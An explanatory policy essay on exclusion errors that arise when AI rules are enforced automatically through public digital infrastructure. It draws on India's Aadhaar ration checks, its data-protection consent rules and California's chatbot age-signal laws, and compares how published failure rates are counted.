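# Exclusion errors when AI safeguards are enforced automatically by public digital infrastructure

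## What an exclusion error is, and what it means for infrastructure to enforce a rule

An exclusion error happens when someone fails a check they are entitled to pass. The phrase comes from research on welfare programmes, where the check usually determines whether a poor household gets food or money. Exclusion errors matter for artificial intelligence because governments have begun to propose, and in some places to require, that shared digital systems enforce AI rules automatically. Under such a scheme, a national identity number, a digital record of consent or an age credential determines whether a person may use a service or whether a company may use some data. The system blocks anyone who fails the check, including people who should have passed.

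Much of this is still only planned for AI, but the checks are older. India routinely scans fingerprints when handing out subsidised food, and economists have measured who lost food as a result. Their work is the fullest evidence available on exclusion errors at national scale, though applying it to AI takes some inference, because a chatbot account differs from a food ration.

### Four outcomes, two errors

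Any check involves both whether the rule entitles a person to what they are asking for and whether the system lets them have it. Suppose a law allows only adults to use a chatbot with 100 million accounts. The company has to run an automated check on every account holder, meaning that software allows or refuses each one without a human decision.

| | The check allows | The check refuses |
|---|---|---|
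| Adult (entitled) | Correct | Exclusion error: an adult loses access |
| Child (not entitled) | Leakage: a child gets in | Correct |

Different fields use different names for the two errors. Economists call them errors of exclusion and inclusion, as in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020), a study of India's food rations. Biometric engineers, who build fingerprint and face recognition, call an exclusion error a false rejection or false non-match, and an inclusion error a false acceptance or false match. People who build AI safeguards mostly say "false positive" for a harmless request that a filter blocks and "false negative" for a harmful one that it misses.

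The word "positive" means different things in different systems. For an abuse filter, a positive is an alarm, so a wrongly blocked person is a false positive. For a fingerprint matcher, a positive is a match, so a wrongly rejected person is a false negative. A regulator who asks both teams for their false positive rate will get rates for opposite errors. "Exclusion error" and "leakage" are safer terms because they describe what happened to the person rather than what the software was designed to detect.

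The law determines who is entitled, and no sensor can detect entitlement directly. The chatbot's age check would use a face, a document or a credential as a proxy for being at least eighteen. Every exclusion error arises from a mismatch between the proxy and the legal fact, as when an adult fails the age check.

Some of that gap comes from a trade-off. A fingerprint scanner scores how closely a finger matches a stored print and passes anyone whose score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more genuine people, and lowering it does the reverse. Muralidharan and colleagues call managing this trade-off the core design issue in setting identity requirements. But many exclusion errors do nothing to reduce leakage. If a clerk mistypes a woman's number on a list, she goes without and the mistake stops no impostors. A designer can remove errors like that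 without loosening the identity requirements.

Leakage covers more than one cell of the table. Muralidharan and colleagues measure it as the value of the goods the government sends out minus the value beneficiaries receive, so it includes theft anywhere along the way. Banerjee (2026), in *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*, points out that an identity check can stop only one form of leakage, in which someone other than the rightful recipient collects the benefit. The check cannot stop grain from being diverted from a government warehouse to the open market, or a dealer from scanning the rightful recipient's finger and then handing over too little.

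Exclusion and leakage can happen in a single act, as when a shopkeeper turns away an entitled family and sells its grain to someone else. Less leakage therefore doesn't always mean more exclusion, and a government that wants to reduce both may need to examine what shopkeepers do before it examines the scanners.

### The systems that do the checking

Digital public infrastructure means shared digital systems for identity, payment or data exchange on which many public and private services build. In August 2023, ministers of the G20 group of large economies agreed to describe it as secure and interoperable systems that give fair access to services across a whole society, under law and enabling rules (G20, *Outcome Document & Chair's Summary*, 2023). They listed digital identity, digital payments and data sharing with consent among its basic parts, and noted that the concept was still evolving.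 The most important feature for exclusion errors is that many services share these parts. Payne and Canales (2026), in *Human Rights Impact Assessment for Digital Public Infrastructure*, warn that trouble in one component, such as identity, can cascade into payments or data sharing. They cite reports that Uganda's national identity system left out more than 500,000 people, limiting their access to services and civic life. Uganda also used the system to register and verify voters in its 2021 election.

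Aadhaar is India's national identity number. The government links each number to the holder's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph, and had issued more than 1.24 billion numbers by the time Muralidharan and colleagues revised their paper in 2021. At enrolment, the system compares a person's biometrics with everyone else's to prevent anyone from getting two numbers. Later, it authenticates holders by checking whether the number and fingerprint they give match. This confirms who they are, but not whether they are poor enough to qualify for cheap grain. That information is in a separate database, and an official or shopkeeper must first link the two records, a step called seeding. Banerjee describes Aadhaar as a single, permanent identifier that works as a common key across banking, telecoms, taxation and welfare. In September 2018, India's Supreme Court allowed the government to require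 it for social programmes.

The Public Distribution System is the welfare programme in which Indians have most often faced that requirement at a shop counter. It sells subsidised grain to households with a ration card. According to Muralidharan and colleagues, the National Food Security Act of 2013 obliges the government to cover 75% of the rural population and 50% of the urban population, and entitles eligible households to 5 kilograms of grain per member each month. When they wrote, the programme ran through more than 527,000 "Fair Price Shops" and cost about 1% of GDP. Rice sold for 3 rupees a kilogram and wheat for 2, which was 80 to 90% below the market price. This gap tempts dealers to sell the grain on the open market instead. The most recent national estimate Muralidharan and colleagues could find was that 42% of the grain did not reach the intended households in 2011–12.

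The fingerprint check was meant to deal with that temptation. Customers used to show a paper card, and the dealer kept paper records. Under the new system, the household has to get an Aadhaar number and link it to the ration card, and a member has to scan a finger on the shop's machine at every purchase. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million people in the eastern state of Jharkhand lost their rations at some point while the state was introducing this check and stricter accounting for grain.

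### Writing the law into the system

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. The guidelines, drafted by a committee under the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, recommend what India calls a techno-legal approach. Officials and engineers turn a legal requirement into technical standards and protocols that the system applies automatically, so that "digital architecture enforces what law requires". The committee recommended doing this in India through digital public infrastructure such as Aadhaar and UPI, the country's instant payment system, to reach users on a huge scale. It also expected automation to cut administrative work.

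Volunteers at iSPIRT, an Indian technology think tank, had already used nearly the same phrase in September 2025, in *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*, which the committee cited. Sharad Sharma, an iSPIRT co-founder, sat on the committee.

The committee uses consent tokens as its worked example. India's Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, first deployed in finance, lets a person give permission for a particular use of their data, and a digital token carries that permission. A company that asks for the data without a valid token gets nothing because, as the iSPIRT volunteers explain, the cryptographic handshake between the two systems fails. Nobody has to sue or fine the company. But if the customer really did agree and the token is faulty, there is no one at the other end who can see that, and a person waiting for a loan could suffer as a result.

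Exclusion errors come only from techno-legal measures that allow or refuse use, and some measures do neither. The committee's examples include methods for showing that an AI system made a picture, and the iSPIRT volunteers also want tamper-evident logs of what AI systems do. A wrong log may get somebody into trouble later, but it doesn't turn anyone away at the moment of use.

The Guidelines are recommendations and have no legal force by themselves. The committee judged that India did not need a separate AI law for now, proposed voluntary measures first, and wanted techno-legal tools to support existing rules "where appropriate". Sinha (2025) argues in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* that the document is largely industry self-regulation and treats AI as an extension of India's existing infrastructure. That reading seems fair. Still, government interest in the techno-legal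 approach has continued. A white paper from the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, summarised by the Independent Directors Databank (2026), also proposes building legal obligations into system design instead of relying only on regulation after the event.

### Refusing beforehand and punishing afterwards

Most law, by contrast, is enforced after people act. If they break a rule, an official may catch them and a court may punish them. The committee kept this method for AI. It wants regulators to enforce the law where the use of an AI system has broken it, to deter further offences.

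Rahul Matthan, a lawyer who joined the drafting committee in 2025, had set out the difference between the two methods a year and a half earlier in *The Zone of Mischief*. He observes that a policeman will probably forgive a driver who runs a red light on the way to hospital. When engineers write a rule into a transaction system, no one can make such an exception, and an unlawful transaction cannot go ahead even if every party to it agrees. Matthan supports techno-legal regulation, and in the essay he worries mainly about innovation, because if no one can ever cross a legal limit, no one finds out that it is set in the wrong place.

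Matthan's driver, however, did break the law and was asking for leniency, whereas the victim of an exclusion error has broken no law and needs only to have the facts corrected. Enforcing a rule without leniency can be right if the legislature wants that, but someone excluded by mistake is still owed an answer.

The two methods also differ in who has to do the work when a decision is wrong.

| | Punishment afterwards | Refusal beforehand |
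|---|---|---|
| A rule-breaker gets away with it | The regulator must find and prove the breach; people harmed by it wait | The regulator must notice that the check failed; people harmed by it wait |
| Someone within the rules is wrongly accused or refused | The regulator must make its case; the accused can usually carry on meanwhile | The refused person must get the decision reversed, and goes without meanwhile |

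The top row barely changes, but in the bottom row the burden moves from the institution to the individual. When a rule is enforced by punishment afterwards, an innocent person is left alone unless an official acts, whereas an automatic refusal stands until an official reverses it. The person refused has to work out what went wrong and which office can fix it, then prove their case there, and they bear the whole delay until someone agrees with them. An adult wrongly refused by the hypothetical age check loses access to a chatbot during that time, while a family wrongly refused at a ration shop misses meals that a later correction can't replace.

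Institutions may not notice when their systems wrongly exclude someone. A regulator that prosecutes an innocent company loses publicly in court, but when a fingerprint scanner rejects the right person, the log shows the same failed transaction that an impostor would have caused.

The best argument for refusing beforehand comes from the iSPIRT volunteers, who write that India lacks the judges and auditors to police AI for 1.4 billion people, and that without automatic enforcement the first to suffer will be those who cannot afford lawyers or find their way through a bureaucracy. A right that only a court can protect does little for someone who will never reach a court, while an automatic check that stops a company from taking personal data without consent protects that person with no effort on their part.

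But once the gate is running, the shortage of judges becomes a shortage of people to hear complaints about the gate, and those complaints come from the same citizens who cannot afford lawyers. The volunteers' argument is therefore strongest where the gate mostly refuses companies, which have staff to pursue an error, and weakest where it refuses individuals. The volunteers themselves acknowledge limits to automation. They say that anyone who codifies a rule must also document its exceptions, and that present technology may be unable to enforce some data protection duties in advance, in which case violations can only be checked for afterwards.

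The committee did ask for human review at critical decision points, where appropriate, and for complaint channels in several languages that respond within reasonable timelines. The length of a "reasonable" timeline matters much more when a system refuses people beforehand, because they are shut out while they wait. Shared infrastructure can make the wait longer. Payne and Canales note that repairing harm becomes complex once such a system is embedded in public administration. A person with one wrong identity record can have to dispute it separately with the bank, the phone company and the ration shop.

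## Which AI rules public infrastructure enforces now or may enforce soon

Most of the checks that could wrongly shut someone out of an AI service have a start date but have not started. California's device-based age signal begins on 1 January 2027, and India's duty to verify parental consent begins in mid-May 2027. India's proposal to pass AI training data through consent tokens has no start date. Only California's chatbot law and India's labelling rules are specific to AI. The others are general rules about personal data or age that cover chatbots as well as games, shops and social networks.

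### Parental consent in India

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before processing the personal data of anyone under 18. Running a chatbot account almost always involves processing personal data, so the requirement applies to AI companies that accept Indian children as users.

Rule 10 of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) requires the company to check that the person claiming to be the parent is an adult whom the authorities could identify if a law required it. The company can use reliable identity and age details it already holds, details the person volunteers, or a "virtual token" that an officially authorised body issues to stand for those details. A parent can also share verified details or a token through a digital locker, such as DigiLocker,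 the government's online store for official documents. Rule 10 does not make Aadhaar compulsory.

In the ministry's illustrations, a girl asks to open an account and names her mother. If the mother already uses the platform, the platform checks the details it has on file for her. If she doesn't, it checks the mother's identity and age against details from an official source or a token. The platform can't process the girl's data to create the account until that check succeeds, so a girl whose mother has no usable documents can't use the chatbot.

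Rule 10 takes effect in mid-May 2027, eighteen months after the government published the Rules. The notification is dated 13 November 2025, while PIB, the government's press office, gives 14 November. In January 2026 the ministry proposed to Meta, Google, Apple and others that some provisions start sooner. Takshashila's *MeitY considers reducing DPDPA compliance timelines* (2026) lists the provisions the ministry wanted to start immediately, including rules on cross-border transfers and government requests for information. Rule 10 isn't among them. In September, *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* (Sharma, 2026) still gave 13 May 2027 as the start date for the main rules.

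Commentators disagree about whether the company must also check the child's own age. Rule 10 contains no such requirement. In all four of its illustrations, the company learns that the user is a child because the child says so or a parent opens the account for her. Rule 10 also doesn't require proof that the adult is the child's parent. The drafters could have required it, as they did in Rule 11, which makes the company verify that a court or other competent body appointed the lawful guardian of a person with a disability. The Tribune's *Govt notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules* nonetheless described the illustrations as including checks on "age, identity and parental status", which is more than the text requires.

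The wider reading has a practical basis, because Rule 10 also obliges the company to adopt measures "to ensure" that a parent consents before it processes any child's data. A company can't ensure that without knowing which of its users are children, so a cautious company will check the age of every user in India, including adults. WhatsApp has begun testing an optional age confirmation there ahead of the new requirements, according to the Free Press Journal's *DPDP Act Impact* (2026). Companies will also need to read Rule 10 alongside a government order that clarifies consent for children and people with disabilities, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026).

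As the Rules are written, any identifiable adult who claims to be the parent can pass the check, so some people who are not the parent will get through. A real parent who has no account, digital locker or official document to hand will fail.

### Consent tokens, for banking and perhaps for AI training

Rule 4 of India's data protection (DPDP) rules took effect on 13 November 2026 and lets firms apply to the new Data Protection Board to become consent managers (Verma, 2026, *DPDP Dilemma*). A consent manager is a registered intermediary through which a person can give, review and withdraw consent in one place. India Briefing's *India DPDP Act Phase 2* (2026) reports that the registration portal has opened, but Verma questions whether the Board is ready for the work.

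The Board can suspend or cancel a consent manager's registration after a hearing, and can give directions to protect the people affected. Those directions could be important because, if the Board suspends a firm that manages consent for thousands of people, services could stop recognising consents those people never withdrew.

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* discuss extending the consent tokens of the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) from finance to AI development, under the name "DEPA for AI Training". Developers would get personal data for training only through the permission system, with privacy-preserving techniques applied as the data goes in, so that an auditor could later see what data they had used and with whose permission.

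The committee warned that privacy-preserving techniques can lower a model's scores on some benchmarks. It also warned that the system has little effect after training, because permission to use a medical record does not stop the finished model from giving bad medical advice. The committee wanted these trade-offs examined before anyone adopts the approach, and wanted audits for bias, transparency frameworks and sector-specific regulation used alongside it. It thought techno-legal measures work best when tested beforehand.

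Errors in such a system would be hard to see. A bank customer notices a missing loan, but a person whose token fails on the way into a training set will probably never learn that their record was left out. The harm would be visible only across many records. If valid tokens failed more often for people with old phones or misspelled records, the model would learn less about people like them and might serve them worse. The committee asks for representative datasets, and a consent gate that failed more often for some groups would make them less representative.

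### Labels on synthetic content

India amended its information technology rules in February 2026 to cover AI-generated media. Legal 500's *India Artificial Intelligence* quotes the definition, which covers audio and visual material created or altered by computer so that it appears real, and that viewers are likely to find indistinguishable from a natural person or a real event. This definition is awkward to apply automatically because it depends on how a viewer would perceive the material. Software can look for a watermark or statistical traces of a generator, but neither shows whether a viewer would be fooled.

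A label excludes people only if a platform acts on it by blocking or removing posts. If a detector then misclassifies a photographer's genuine picture as synthetic, the photographer is wrongly excluded, like the wrongly refused adult. The committee's call for global content authentication standards "with a focus on certifying information as genuine" could widen the problem. Once certificates are common, platforms and viewers may doubt real footage that lacks one, and people with cheap or old cameras are the most likely to lack one.

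### Age checks for chatbots in California

California has gone furthest in tying an AI rule to a shared digital check. Its earlier chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026). The law's special duties towards children covered only users whom the operator knew to be minors, so a company that never asked users' ages had little to do to meet them (text in ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*).

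Governor Gavin Newsom signed its successor, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Known as Adam's Law, it is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators of companion chatbots either to determine each user's age through the state's Digital Age Assurance Act or to give every user the protections meant for children. The protections start on 1 July 2027. The law exempts chatbots that universities offer only for education and those that employers offer only to staff.

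Under the Digital Age Assurance Act, which California passed in 2025 and amended in September 2026, the adult who sets up a phone or computer enters the age or birth date of its main user. The operating system then tells each app which of four age brackets that user is in: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws* points out that nobody has to show photo identification. The legislative analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 1043* (2025) calls the result a "signaling infrastructure" that developers can rely on to comply with other California laws requiring age verification. The state has thus created shared digital infrastructure in the sense of the previous section, though private companies such as Apple and Google will run most of it.

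Under the amended text published by CalMatters (2026), an adult may be treated as a child for several reasons. Someone may mistype a birth year and end up in a child's age bracket. The signal describes the device's main user, so a father who borrows his twelve-year-old daughter's tablet may be identified as a child. The Act does not cover suppliers of open-source operating systems, so an app running on one may receive no signal. The chatbot operator must then rely on an age determination under a different California statute or treat everyone as a child.

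An adult misclassified as a child gets a restricted chatbot. By default, it keeps no lasting memory of past conversations, sends no push notifications, and limits use to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings, and if no parent's account is linked, the company must leave them as they are. A forty-year-old woman whose phone lists her age as fourteen has no parent's account to link. The Act also forbids the company to prompt her to change her age information, so she has to find out for herself that a setting on her phone is causing the restrictions.

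Her one way out is that a company holding "clear and convincing information" that the signal is wrong must use that information instead. The Act counts age information that an account holder has shared with the developer, but this helps her only if the company has such information and looks at it. SB 1119 also lets operators bar children altogether, and a company that did so would shut her out of the chatbot entirely.

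Four US senators want to extend the device signal nationwide. Their bill, the *Digital Age Assurance Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), went to a Senate committee in July. It would have browsers and certain websites, as well as apps, request the signal.

The European Commission has published a design for an age-verification app that EU countries can adapt. The user presents an identity document once, at set-up, and the app can then prove to a website that the user is over a given age without revealing their name or birth date. The app is meant for adult websites and other age-restricted services and is not specific to AI. Because the age comes from a document, a typing mistake can't cause an adult to be treated as a child. But people without a document can't set up the app, whereas in California they can type in an age.

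### The white paper on techno-legal governance

The Indian government's fullest statement of where this might lead is the Principal Scientific Adviser's white paper, *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*, published on 23 January 2026. It creates no duties, and the Free Press Journal's *Indian Govt Unveils White Paper On Techno-Legal Framework To Strengthen AI Governance* reports that it belongs to a series of "explanatory knowledge documents". A summary by the law firm AMLEGALS, *Top 14 Insights from “Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance”*, lists the framework's four foundations: standardised automated checks, audit trails that make accountability measurable, low-cost compliance through public infrastructure, and readiness for future technology. The Independent Directors Databank lists that infrastructure as Aadhaar, DigiLocker, UPI and DEPA.

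The white paper also distinguishes AI users from AI subjects, and Vision IAS's *White Paper on 'Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework'* (2026) lists the difficulty of telling them apart as a challenge. A user operates the system, while a subject is someone its output affects. For example, a teenager talking to a chatbot is a user, while a widow whose pension claim is scored by an AI model is a subject, though she may never use the system or know that it exists.

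Most of the checks above apply to users, whereas the Indian welfare evidence is mostly about subjects like the widow. The distinction matters for exclusion errors because a user refused by an age check at least sees a message and knows which company refused her, while a subject may see only that the pension didn't arrive. Appeal arrangements designed for users, such as a button in an app, will not reach subjects.

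### Why governments want this, and what critics object to

The main attraction of automatic enforcement is its scale. A regulator can inspect a few hundred companies a year, whereas a check inside the operating system reaches every app that has to ask for it, including apps from firms unknown to inspectors. Compliance is also cheap for firms. A small developer in California will request an existing signal instead of buying an age-verification service, and the white paper also promises low-cost compliance for India.

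Uniformity is another advantage. Every Californian app receives the same four age brackets, and the Act requires operating system providers to hold their own apps to at least the same restrictions as everyone else's. No official decides individual cases, so bribes and grudges can't affect the outcome. Supporters can also cite privacy. An app that learns only that a user is "18 or over" doesn't hold a passport scan that could be stolen, and the Act lets the operating system send only the minimum information necessary.

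These advantages depend on whether the infrastructure holds the fact the law requires. DigiLocker can show that a woman is 38, but her proof of age can't show that the girl beside her is her daughter. A phone has only the information someone typed into it. Uniform enforcement also repeats mistakes, because one mistyped birth year goes to every app on the device. And some of the discretion has merely moved from officials to companies, which choose whether to check ages, limit everyone or bar children.

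Indian critics have focused on who can complete the check. Kennedy (2026), in *What India’s Online Child Safety Rules Must Get Right*, accepts that parental consent has a legitimate purpose with young children, but argues that it becomes a problem "when it is the only route to access". Gaur (2026), in *Protecting children in the digital age*, observes that verifiable consent assumes a level of digital awareness that many households lack, and that parents often approve requests mechanically. If both are right, the check excludes some children whose parents would have agreed after careful thought, and admits others whose parents approved the request without reading it. Rule 12 exempts certain classes of company and certain purposes from parental consent, so the objection is weaker in those cases.

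Other objections are to the rule itself, so even a perfect age check would not resolve them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Newsom to veto a social media bill that he signed on the same day as SB 1119. CalMatters reported that the group thought the bill amounted to a ban for under-16s that would cut them off from essential information.

The penalties in the California statutes are also lopsided. SB 1119 allows civil penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. The Digital Age Assurance Act allows up to $2,500 and $7,500, again per affected child, and protects companies that act in good faith from liability for a wrong signal. Neither statute sets a penalty for each adult wrongly treated as a child, although the Attorney General could still seek an injunction against a company that ignored clear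 evidence that a user was an adult. A company that wants to limit its legal risk therefore has good reason to treat adults whose age is in doubt as children. For this reason, OpenAI's support for SB 1119 and the support of Meta, Google, Snap and OpenAI for the original Digital Age Assurance Act are weak evidence that the system will serve misjudged adults well.

DT Next's *Flagging governance risks* reports the white paper's warning that AI deployment will probably keep outpacing safeguards until the proposed mechanisms work at scale. This is a reason to build the mechanisms faster, but also a reason to expect that governments will switch some of them on before anyone has measured whom they refuse.

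The checks stood as follows on 5 December 2026.

| Rule | What the check tests | Credential or record | What happens on failure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Rule 10 on parental consent | Whether the claimed parent is an identifiable adult | Details on file, details the parent provides, or an official or DigiLocker token | The company can't process the child's data, so no account | Enacted; starts mid-May 2027 |
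| India, DEPA in finance | Whether the customer permitted this use of the data | Consent token | The data doesn't move | In operation |
| India, DEPA for AI Training | Whether a person permitted the use of their data in training | Consent token | The record stays out of the training set | Proposed |
| India, rules on synthetic content | Whether realistic media is computer-made | Labels or watermarks | A wrong or missing label; removal if the platform chooses it | In force since February 2026 |
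| California, Digital Age Assurance Act | Age bracket of the device's main user | Age that an adult entered at device set-up | The app receives the wrong bracket or none | Enacted; starts 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 on companion chatbots | Whether the user is under 18 | The device signal, or an age determination under another state law | Child settings, or refusal where the operator bars children | Enacted; protections start 1 July 2027 |
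| United States, Digital Age Assurance Act of 2026 | The user's age | Age that the user gives to the operating system | Apps and websites may apply child protections to an adult | Proposed |
| EU age-verification app | Whether the user is over a given age | Identity document at set-up, then an anonymous proof of age | No proof, so the service may refuse | Published for countries to adapt; not specific to AI |

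## How an eligible person comes to be refused

A family entitled to subsidised grain can lose it when a check fails at the shop counter or when an official in a government office strikes its ration card off a list. A customer whose check fails knows that something has gone wrong, but a family whose card is struck off may not find out until its next visit to the shop.

### One ration purchase, step by step

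The problem can begin years before the purchase, when a person enrols in Aadhaar. If four attempts to record someone's biometrics fail to give a good reading, the operator may save a poor one anyway, a procedure known as "forced capture". *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*, an audit by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, reports that the Authority (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, adopted the procedure to include more people. People with faint fingerprints did get a number that way, but UIDAI then compares every later scan with the faint print. The remedy is to scan the fingers again, and in 2018–19 Aadhaar holders made 22.3 million voluntary biometric updates, for which UIDAI charged a fee. The auditors took this number as a sign of frequent failures at the counter, but it is only a rough sign because people also update after an injury or because ten years have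 passed.

Operators sometimes make typing mistakes. Venkateswarlu Kuruva and Chakradhar Buddha of LibTech India, a group that studies welfare technology, describe in IDR a 17-year-old in Andhra Pradesh whose Aadhaar card had his own photograph but someone else's name, father's name and birth date. His family didn't notice until a college refused him. Children must also give new biometrics at five and again at fifteen. By November 2019 UIDAI had deactivated about 4.1 million numbers because the holders had missed an update.

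The second job is seeding, and it fails when two records disagree. In *Aadhaar Failures*, the economist Reetika Khera describes Sanni Tuti, whose misspelt name on Aadhaar did not match the other database, and Dukhni Devi, who had been waiting 13 months since handing in her papers. In *How to hold algorithms accountable in India*, Buddha tells Rebelo (2025) that many Adivasis, members of India's indigenous peoples, have several names with different spellings, and that one wrong letter can exclude them from a government work scheme. Muralidharan and colleagues found that households in Jharkhand that had not linked their cards before the fingerprint check was introduced tended to be poorer and less educated than the rest. The ration database has only an empty field for such a household, so an official can't tell the card of Dukhni Devi, who did everything the office asked of her, from one that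 belongs to nobody.

At the shop, the dealer needs a working sales machine, a fingerprint reader, an internet connection and an answer from UIDAI's servers, all at the same moment. A paper summarised in RICE Institute's *Aadhaar biometrics and the PDS in Jharkhand* describes all four as undependable. If each worked 95% of the time (an invented figure), independently of the others, all four would work together only 81% of the time. Kuruva and Buddha report that a faulty machine in Bandaveedhi, a village in Andhra Pradesh, left nearly 400 residents without rations. Local officials had no authority to override it, and getting help from the state's IT staff took months. A machine that isn't working sends no requests, so an outage like this would not raise UIDAI's failure rate.

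If the connection holds, UIDAI compares the scan with the stored print and sends back a yes or a no. Two scans of the same finger are never identical, so the answer depends on the threshold. In 2018 UIDAI told the Supreme Court of India that this matching was one-to-one and therefore, in that sense, "not probabilistic" (*Justice K.S.Puttaswamy(Retd) vs Union Of India*, 2018), but one-to-one means only that the computer compares the scan with a single person's record. A 2012 study in rural areas, also described in the judgment, found 96.5% accuracy with a person's best finger and 99.3% with two, and found that 98.13% of people could authenticate by fingerprint at all. If the same share held among all 1.24 billion Aadhaar holders, about 23 million of them could not.

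Officials have changed their account of whose fingerprints fail. In 2018 UIDAI denied that successful authentication depended on age and acknowledged only a slightly higher fingerprint failure rate above 70, according to Identity Week's *UIDAI denies age is a factor in authentication*. In August 2025 a minister told parliament that old age and manual labour wear fingerprints out. His answer, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025), recommended face and iris scans for people with worn prints.

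Those methods exclude people too. The India Forum's *Rights in the Aadhaar Machine* (2025) notes that ageing can make iris scans fail. It also describes a Supreme Court case brought by people with facial injuries and visual impairments who were shut out of services because identity checks required them to blink or line up their faces with a template. In April 2025 the court ruled that such exclusions violated their rights.

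Practice can fall far short of the official procedure for people who cannot give fingerprints. UIDAI assured the Supreme Court of India in 2018 that a person with leprosy, which can destroy the fingers, could use an iris scan, failing that a mobile phone, and failing that a backup that the agency paying the benefit was required to provide. In July 2026 the Marathi newspaper Deshonnati reported that Ganpat Ramchandra Shrimangale, a 70-year-old in Maharashtra who had lost all his fingers to the disease, could not complete Aadhaar verification and that his pension had stopped three years earlier.

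When a scan fails, the dealer can try again with another finger or another member of the family. UIDAI told the auditors that later attempts may succeed after the first fails. How much this helps depends on why the scan failed. Suppose one scan in ten fails. If the failures are random, as when a finger slips, only one customer in a thousand will fail three times in a row. If they all come from customers whose fingers are too worn to scan, one customer in ten will fail every time. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how much retrying helps. A widow who lives alone also has no relative to scan in her place.

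The dealer completes the purchase with an entry in the machine, which can be false even when the fingerprint match is correct. In Jharkhand, some customers scanned their fingers for more grain than they received, and the digital record showed a full ration. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, an Ideas for India article by the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues, also describes dealers who give a cardholder nothing, alter the records and keep the grain.

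Drèze and colleagues use the example of Olasi, a widow who lives alone and whose fingerprint scans fail. At first the dealer gives her rice anyway, since it costs him nothing. Then the state begins to deduct from each shop's next delivery any grain that the digital records show as undistributed. Rice given to Olasi without a successful scan now comes out of the dealer's own stock, so he is likely to stop giving it to her. She would then lose her ration because of the change in accounting, even though the fingerprint technology is the same.

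### What the published failure rates count

Published failure rates for Aadhaar range from less than 1% to 49%. Much of the spread comes from whether a figure counts attempts, transactions or people. An attempt is one scan. A transaction is one purchase or request, which may take several attempts, and a person may make many transactions in a year.

The failure rate at a ration shop depends on whether one counts scans, customers, purchases or households. In an invented example, 100 customers, each from a different household, come to a shop one morning. Eighty pass at the first scan, fifteen fail once and then pass, and five fail five times each and go home. Of the 135 scans, 40 failed, or about 30%. Twenty per cent of customers failed at least once, but only 5% of purchases failed. If relatives of four of the five come in that afternoon and pass, 1% of households go without grain.

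UIDAI's failure rates per person come from figures it gave the Supreme Court of India in 2018. It had checked the fingerprints of 616 million Aadhaar holders, and 6.00% of them had failed. For irises, 8.54% of 10.9 million had failed. UIDAI did not explain whether a person counted as failed after one bad scan or only after never succeeding. In the invented shop, the first definition gives a failure rate of 20% and the second gives 5%. Identity Week then reported the totals as numbers of scans, so readers took a rate per person for a rate per attempt. UIDAI recommends iris scans as a backup, yet they had the higher failure rate. This may partly reflect who uses them, if people turn to iris scans because their fingerprints have already failed.

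Transaction figures are no more consistent. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Failure Rate of Biometric Authentication* (2018), another answer to parliament, reported that 91.1% of biometric transactions matched in 2016 and 94.5% in 2017. UIDAI told the auditors that 70–72% of fingerprint transactions had succeeded in 2016–17. The periods overlap, yet the failure rate implied by UIDAI's figures is about four times as high. UIDAI may have counted each retry as a separate transaction for the auditors, but neither document explains the gap, and UIDAI gave the auditors no basis for its numbers.

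Authentication seems to fail more often for government services than on average. UIDAI's chief executive, Ajay Bhushan Pandey, told the Supreme Court in March 2018 that it failed 12% of the time for these services, up from 3.6% in 2013, according to The Quint's *Aadhaar Authentication for Govt Services Fails 12% of Time*. This rate is a poor guide to how many people are refused, because the same person can fail some attempts and pass others. Five of 26 attempts to authenticate Pandey himself had failed, according to The Quint's *UIDAI CEO Tries to Authenticate His Aadhaar, 19% of Attempts Fail*.

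The best-known failure rate is 49% for Jharkhand, from the finance ministry's *Economic Survey* for 2016–17, which the auditors quote. The same passage gives 37% for Rajasthan, 6% for Gujarat and 5% for one district of Andhra Pradesh, without a denominator for any of them. UIDAI could neither confirm nor correct these estimates because, as it told the Supreme Court of India, it does not track where authentications take place and so has no rates by state. A Scroll.in report on Drèze's analysis of Ranchi, a district of Jharkhand, says that cardholders received only 49% of their grain entitlement after the biometric check became compulsory. That figure does not support the 49% failure rate, because it measures grain received.

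| Failure rate | Period | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% with one finger, 0.7% with two | 2012 | Fingerprint authentication in a rural study | Supreme Court of India |
| 49% Jharkhand, 37% Rajasthan, 6% Gujarat | 2016–17 | Not stated | Comptroller and Auditor General of India |
| 28–30% | 2016–17 | Fingerprint transactions | Comptroller and Auditor General of India |
| 24–26% | 2019–20 | Fingerprint transactions | Comptroller and Auditor General of India |
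| 5.5% | 2017 | Biometric transactions | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
| 12% | 2018 | Authentications for government services | The Quint |
| 6.00% fingerprint, 8.54% iris | Given to the court in 2018 | People | Supreme Court of India |

None of these rates is an exclusion rate, because some of the failures are attempts by impostors whom the system was right to stop. In its 2018 answer, the ministry denied that a "No" is a failed authentication at all, because it correctly confirms that the submitted details don't match the stored ones. By that standard, refusing Olasi isn't a failure either, since her worn print doesn't match the stored one.

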